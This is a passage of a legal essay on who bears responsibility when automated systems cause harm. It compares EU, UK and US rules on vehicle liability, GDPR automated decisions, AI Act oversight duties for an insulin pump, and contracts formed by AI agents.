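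The immunity covers criminal charges, while compensation falls under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims first and can then pursue whoever was at fault, including the maker. The victims include the insured user, who is in a far better position under this Act than in Germany. Her own fault can still reduce the payment, and she gets nothing if the sole cause of the accident was her carelessness in letting the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate.

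Almost nobody can rely on these British rules yet. Parliament passed the act in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations to take effect, and the government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. No car on sale to the public counted as automated when the act passed. A British driver using today's driver assistance still counts as an ordinary driver and has no immunity.

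### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, so the maker of an AI agent can be liable, like a carmaker. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers cars sold before then.

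Article 13 distinguishes users from bystanders more sharply than any American rule described here. When a defect causes harm, the maker remains fully liable to the injured person even if a third party's conduct contributed, but a court may reduce or remove that liability if the injured person's own fault contributed. The 1985 directive has much the same rule.

If a European court heard a case like *Benavides*, with a proven defect and a driver who was 67% at fault, the maker would owe Angulo his entire loss and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. In Florida, the maker owed him a third. A driver in Europe with the same injuries could receive a third or nothing, depending on national law. European courts would also value the injuries much lower than the Miami jury did, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

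Under another change, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if an injured person presents a plausible claim. If the maker fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can rebut the presumption. This rule might have shortened the argument about McGee's data.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In December 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's Product Liability Act of 1989. National laws and courts will still determine how much a user's fault reduces her compensation, so two drivers who make the same mistake in the same model of car could receive different sums in different countries.

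### Does the power to override make the user responsible?

Makers often defend against these claims by saying that the user could have overridden the machine and didn't. Whether this defense is good depends on whether she had a real override. The five conditions give different results for three of the accidents.

| Condition | Key Largo driver | Mountain View driver | Ethiopian 737 MAX crew |
|---|---|---|---|
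| Knew of the control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could use it in time | Yes, if he had been watching | Doubtful, with about six seconds and no alert | Only before the aircraft was badly out of trim |
| It changed the outcome | Yes, braking would have stopped the car | Yes | Partly, as it stopped MCAS but left the nose down |
| The change lasted | Yes | Yes, for that manoeuvre | Yes, while the switches stayed off |
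| The cost was bearable | Yes | Yes | No, the pilots had to pull with 94 pounds of force |

McGee had a real override. He had braked at that sign dozens of times, and the car didn't resist. His case therefore supports the makers' argument better than the other cases do, but it still doesn't clear Tesla, because a user's ability to prevent the harm doesn't show that the maker couldn't have prevented it too.

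The argument fails when the override is only apparent. In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) uses "quasi-automation" for systems in which a human can do little more than rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. His examples include border police who in practice have to search every passenger an algorithm flags, and drivers of cars that steer themselves. He suspects that the driver is there partly to reassure the public and to guarantee that a specific person will be liable after an accident. He argues that people with little agency shouldn't bear much liability.

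Wagner lists seven things to check:

1. How much time the person has.
2. How well qualified the person is for the task.
3. How much liability the person bears if something goes wrong.
4. How much support the person gets.
5. Whether the person has to adapt to the system or the system serves the person.
6. Whether the person has all the relevant information.
7. Whether the person has the authority to change the decision and regularly does so.

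McGee seems to have had enough time and authority to be more than a rubber stamp. The Mountain View driver also had authority, but little time. Neither man had special training in supervising a machine, and Wagner counts that lack of training, in drivers generally, as a sign of quasi-automation.

Two of the seven signs are unreliable on their own. Heavy liability may indicate a scapegoat, but surgeons bear heavy liability and have plenty of control. Rare disagreement with the machine is as hard to interpret as a low override rate. A court would do better to rely on whether the user had the time, information and authority to intervene, which it can check against logs and tests.

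Wagner also criticises what he calls binary liability, the assumption that either the human or the machine must be to blame. Pure comparative fault avoids this by letting a jury divide the fault, as the Miami jury did when it split it 67% to 33%. Contributory negligence doesn't, at least for an injured user, because her own small mistake can cancel the maker's liability to her. The 50% cut-offs have the same effect once her share is large enough. Under both rules, a weak override is most valuable to a maker, since it may prevent a partly responsible user from recovering anything.

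Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that such arrangements can make the human a scapegoat, which is close to Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. They class too little power or reaction time as a failure of the process, and fatigue and automation bias as failures of the human. The process category would help a jury avoid blaming users who had too little time to act or whose controls didn't work. The human category needs more care, because some human failures are predictable. If most people stop paying attention after half an hour of watching a car drive well, the maker could have predicted it, and calling it a human failure puts the cost on whichever user happened to be there.

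Ordinary negligence law already handles this by comparing what a person did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. If a maker says the user should have taken over, a court could ask it to prove that ordinary users do. If the maker's own tests found that 90 of 100 unwarned drivers corrected the fault in time, a driver who didn't would need to explain why. If only 20 did, her failure was normal, and a jury seems to have little reason to hold her responsible for two thirds of the loss.

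## Checking whether the law counts the user as the human overseer

Liability law compares what a user did with what she could have done, but only after something has gone wrong. Other laws require an organisation to involve a human before a machine's decision takes effect, or to offer a human review afterwards. A company might claim that it met this duty because the person affected could have rejected the machine's output. Whether that meets the duty depends on the law, and courts have had few chances to rule on it.

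*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that under UK data-protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and is also something the organisation must do. A user's control could therefore change how the law classifies a decision without relieving the organisation of any duty to provide a review.

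### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. Article 22 allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

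If the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", express her point of view and contest the decision. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Decisions based on health or other sensitive data face tighter limits.

Article 22 doesn't explain how much human involvement stops a decision from being solely automated. European regulators addressed this in guidelines, which AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* quotes. Under the guidelines, a controller can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. The guidelines carry weight,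 but they are an interpretation and don't bind courts.

AEPD, the Spanish data-protection regulator, turns this into four tests. The reviewer needs authority to change the outcome, training to evaluate it, enough independence to disagree, and the practical means to do so, including time and information. AEPD calculates that someone checking 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day would have to read 21 pages a minute.

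According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, four Uber drivers tested the rule in court by challenging the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in those decisions. The drivers couldn't reverse a deactivation themselves, so the court didn't have to consider whether the affected person can count as the human involved.

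### The case against counting the user

The wording about human intervention supports the view that a user's override can't fulfill the company's duty. A borrower who rejects a loan offer isn't acting "on the part of the controller". The article also lists human intervention separately from her rights to express her view and contest the decision. If her own objection counted as the intervention, a company could satisfy all three rights without having anyone review what she said.

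The consent exception leads to the same conclusion. A person who has explicitly agreed to an automated decision still has the right to a human review by the company, so her agreement doesn't replace it. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) places responsibility for meaningful review on controllers and notes that the people affected have no influence over its quality.

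However, the right to human intervention applies only to solely automated decisions. It doesn't settle whether a user's control can keep a decision out of that category, which is a matter of interpretation and depends on what the control lets her do.

Suppose a lender's software offers a woman €5,000 for a year at 24% interest, although a careful employee would have offered 9%. If she repays everything at the end of the year, she pays €750 more than she would have at the employee's rate. She can reject the offer, but then she gets no loan, and the software's assessment of her doesn't change. The lender's decision is therefore still solely automated if no employee had a real say in the price, and Article 22 applies if the effect on her is significant enough.

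In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and passes it to another company that relies on it decisively, even though that company formally makes the final decision. By analogy, the price offered to a borrower could be an automated decision even if the borrower can formally accept or refuse it. *SCHUFA* supports this reading but doesn't establish it, because the case concerned two organisations, not a company and the person affected.

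### The case for counting the user

The counter-argument is that someone who freely chooses the outcome has not been subjected to a machine's decision. A lawyer's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, treats a decision as only partly automated if "a natural person" can review the result on its merits and change it, and actually does so. The commentary mainly concerns people working for the controller, but its description also fits a user who changes the result.

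The insulin-pump user who takes 5 units before a run instead of the suggested 7 has replaced the machine's answer with her own. It would be strange to require an employee of the manufacturer to approve her dose. The borrower can't override the machine this way because she can't set her own interest rate.

A pump user may accept 7 units without looking. When an employee approves results by habit, the guidelines treat the decision as automated. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), similarly recommends presuming that a system is automated when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The rule is meant to prevent companies from using an employee as cover. That reason applies less neatly to a user who trusts her pump, because she isn't helping anyone evade the law. A company could still exploit her habits by designing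 a screen that makes 7 units the easy choice and hides the alternative.

The EDPS paper defines oversight as involving a human operator who monitors the system and can intervene. Its examples include a fatal Tesla crash and the two 737 MAX crashes, so in practice its definition covers operators who are also victims. But the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, and calling someone an operator doesn't make her the controller's reviewer.

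The most defensible reading is that a company may treat the user as the decision-maker only if she could really override the machine and choose a different outcome, rather than merely walk away. Otherwise, any company could escape Article 22 by adding a "reject" button to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. But it would be just as awkward if the user could never count as the decision-maker, because companies would then have to review settings that users had chosen for themselves. The Digital Services Act takes a different approach to recommended feeds by requiring the platform to give the user the choice.

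### The UK's version since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies can make significant decisions this way more freely than before, but if they use sensitive data such as health records, they need explicit consent or must meet stricter conditions.

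As safeguards, companies must still tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it, and obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the UK regulator describing the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

The act doesn't specify whose involvement can be meaningful. Its test is looser for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". Read literally, "human being" would include an affected person with a reject button. Parliament chose stricter wording for everyone else, which suggests that an opportunity to say no isn't enough when an ordinary company makes the decision.

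The regulator's draft guidance (ICO, 2026) also defines a decision in a way that favours the borrower. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* quotes the definition as including a conclusion that may "impact or influence actions taken". An offer of 24% interest influences what she does next, even though she can refuse it. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Burges Salmon expected a statutory code of practice to follow later in the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026). The act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

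### The EU's plan to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the first compromise among member states dropped the proposal to weaken the article.

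A second compromise in April 2026 kept the ban and its limited exceptions. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help a lender that has staff available but prefers software, though it wouldn't make the borrower the lender's human reviewer.

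The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes changes on research, sensitive data and breach reports, but mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November 2026, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

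### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of AI systems and the organisations that use them, with the heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used, such as to sort job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under existing safety laws. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules and are mostly exempt from these duties. An AI agent that sorts private email isn't normally high-risk.

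Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
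- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

To meet the last requirement, an insulin pump's stop button might also need an alarm and a reminder to restart, because a user can't safely go without insulin all night.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, but excludes anyone using it for a personal, non-professional activity. This exclusion is reasonable, because a patient shouldn't face penalties for failing to train herself. But the Act doesn't transfer the duties she would have had as a deployer to anyone else.

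Unlike the GDPR's right to human intervention, Article 26 doesn't exclude the affected person. On a literal reading, a delivery company that uses a high-risk system to allocate jobs could train a courier to oversee her own allocations. The company would have to give her real authority to change the result, which few employers would want to do. She would also have an incentive to take the best jobs from her colleagues.

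### A patient using an AI-driven device at home

Suppose a woman buys an insulin pump whose software learns from her glucose readings and adjusts her doses. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the pump would be a high-risk system, because medical-device law requires an outside body to assess a pump that measures glucose and doses insulin automatically. A pump that only follows fixed rules written by its designers might not count as AI, and then only medical-device law would apply.

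| Duty | Who has it if she uses the pump privately |
|---|---|
| Design the pump so that a person can oversee, override and stop it | The maker |
| Explain its limits and the oversight it needs | The maker |
| Make it safe for someone without medical training, and reduce the risk of mistakes | The maker, under medical-device law |
| Monitor its safety after sale | The maker |
| Choose an overseer who is competent and trained | Nobody under Article 26 |
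| Support that overseer in daily use | Nobody under Article 26 |

The maker's duties are settled, but how Article 14 applies to this patient is open to interpretation. The article assumes that a deployer receives the system and assigns people to oversee it, and here there is no deployer. That is a weak reason to conclude that the maker owes the patient no means of oversight, because the general duty covers effective oversight by people while the system is in use, and the patient is the only person there.

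When there is no deployer, the maker should have to build more into the device. The Act lets a maker provide for oversight through the device's features or through measures the deployer carries out. A hospital can arrange training and have a second person watch for errors. The maker can't rely on either when the pump is used at home, so the pump has to show when a reading is doubtful, show the reasons for its suggested dose and have a stop control that is easy to find.

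A clinic could fill part of the gap. If it supplies the pump, sets the glucose target and monitors the data, it may be using the system under its own authority and so count as a deployer. It would then have to assign oversight to someone competent. A nurse who sees the readings the next morning can't override a dose at 3 a.m., so the clinic would probably need the patient as one of its overseers, and would have to train her. If the clinic only prescribes the pump, the case for calling it a deployer is much weaker. Product liability law may entitle her to compensation if a defect injures her, but it doesn't require anyone to train her beforehand.

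None of these AI Act duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems classed by their use and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU adopted the AI part of the omnibus on 29 June 2026, as Society for Computers & Law reports, and the delay is already in force, according to Clubic's *EDRi*. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Medical-device law applies in the meantime.

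### When software makes a contract

In contract law, by contrast, software can bind a person without any human involvement at the time. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in some form in every US state except New York. Under section 14, two automated systems can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. A purchase by a user's agent is therefore not invalid just because she didn't check it.

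Section 10 gives individuals a limited way out. A person can avoid the effect of an erroneous order if all of these conditions are met:

1. She made the error while dealing with the other party's automated system.
2. That system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
3. When she learns of the error, she promptly tells the other party about it and that she didn't intend to be bound.
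4. She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroys it if the other party tells her to.
5. She has not used it or gained any benefit from it.

The seller can't remove this right through its terms and conditions, but it can prevent the right from arising by showing her the order and letting her correct it before she pays.

Suppose a traveller wants one $25 airport lounge pass and ends up with ten, for $250. Her rights depend heavily on who made the mistake and whose software was involved.

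| How the mistake happened | Does section 10 let her cancel? |
|---|---|
| She typed 10 on the airline's website, which had no confirmation page | Yes, if she meets the other conditions |
| She typed 10 in a chat with the airline's own AI agent, which bought them at once | Yes, if she meets the other conditions |
| She typed 10 in a message to her own AI agent, which ordered them | Probably not, because she was dealing with her own software |
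| She asked her own agent for one, and it ordered ten | Probably not, because she didn't make the error |

The last two answers are interpretations. A court could treat the agent as the traveller's tool and its mistake as hers, much as it would treat a faulty keyboard. UETA's official commentary describes such programs as tools, but mainly to explain why the people who use them are responsible for the results. Even if a court treated the mistake as hers, the airline could argue that its confirmation page gave her a chance to correct the order, although she never saw the page because her agent clicked through it.

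This seems hard on the traveller but not obviously unfair, because the airline didn't choose her agent and can't tell how carefully she supervises it. An approval prompt from her own agent doesn't count as the airline giving her a chance to correct the error, although approving the order would be strong evidence that she wanted it. If section 10 doesn't help her, the ordinary law of mistake might, especially if the airline had reason to know about the error.

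The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) deals more directly with mistakes by a user's own agent. UNCITRAL is the United Nations commission on trade law, and its model laws have no legal force until a state enacts them. Under this model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed each of an automated system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes those actions to the person who uses the system, and an unexpected result alone doesn't change that.

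The model law also includes a rule on unexpected actions that states can choose not to adopt. Under this rule, the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. If the traveller's agent buys one lounge pass she never requested, the airline has no reason to suspect a mistake, so she is probably bound by the purchase. If it buys 100 passes for one traveller on one day, for $2,500, the airline's system should arguably have detected the mistake.

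Neither result requires her to have an override. Having one could still count against her, because if she watched her agent add 100 passes to the basket and did nothing, she would struggle to claim that she didn't expect them.

### Whose override counts under each rule

"Text" in the last column means that the wording settles the answer, and "interpretation" means that a court or regulator could disagree.

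| Rule | Who must be able to override or intervene | Does the user's own control count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, whether a decision is solely automated | Someone with authority and competence to change it, under the guidelines | Perhaps, if she can choose another outcome and not just refuse | Interpretation |
| GDPR, right to human intervention | A person acting for the controller | No | Text |
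| UK law, whether a decision is solely automated | Someone whose involvement is meaningful | Perhaps, though a bare power to refuse is probably not enough | Interpretation |
| UK law, right to human intervention | A person acting for the controller | No | Text |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Probably, so the maker should build controls that she can use | Interpretation |
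| AI Act, Article 26 | A competent, trained person chosen by the deployer | Perhaps, if a deployer chooses and trains her | Interpretation |
| AI Act, private use | Nobody has to assign an overseer | Her control discharges no Article 26 duty, because none exists | Text |
| UETA, error on the seller's system | The individual placing the order | Yes, and a chance to correct the error removes this right to cancel | Text |
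| UETA, error by the user's own agent | Unclear | Her agent's approval prompt probably doesn't affect this right | Interpretation |
| UNCITRAL model law | Nobody | It isn't required, but it may affect what she could have expected | Text on the requirement, interpretation on the effect |
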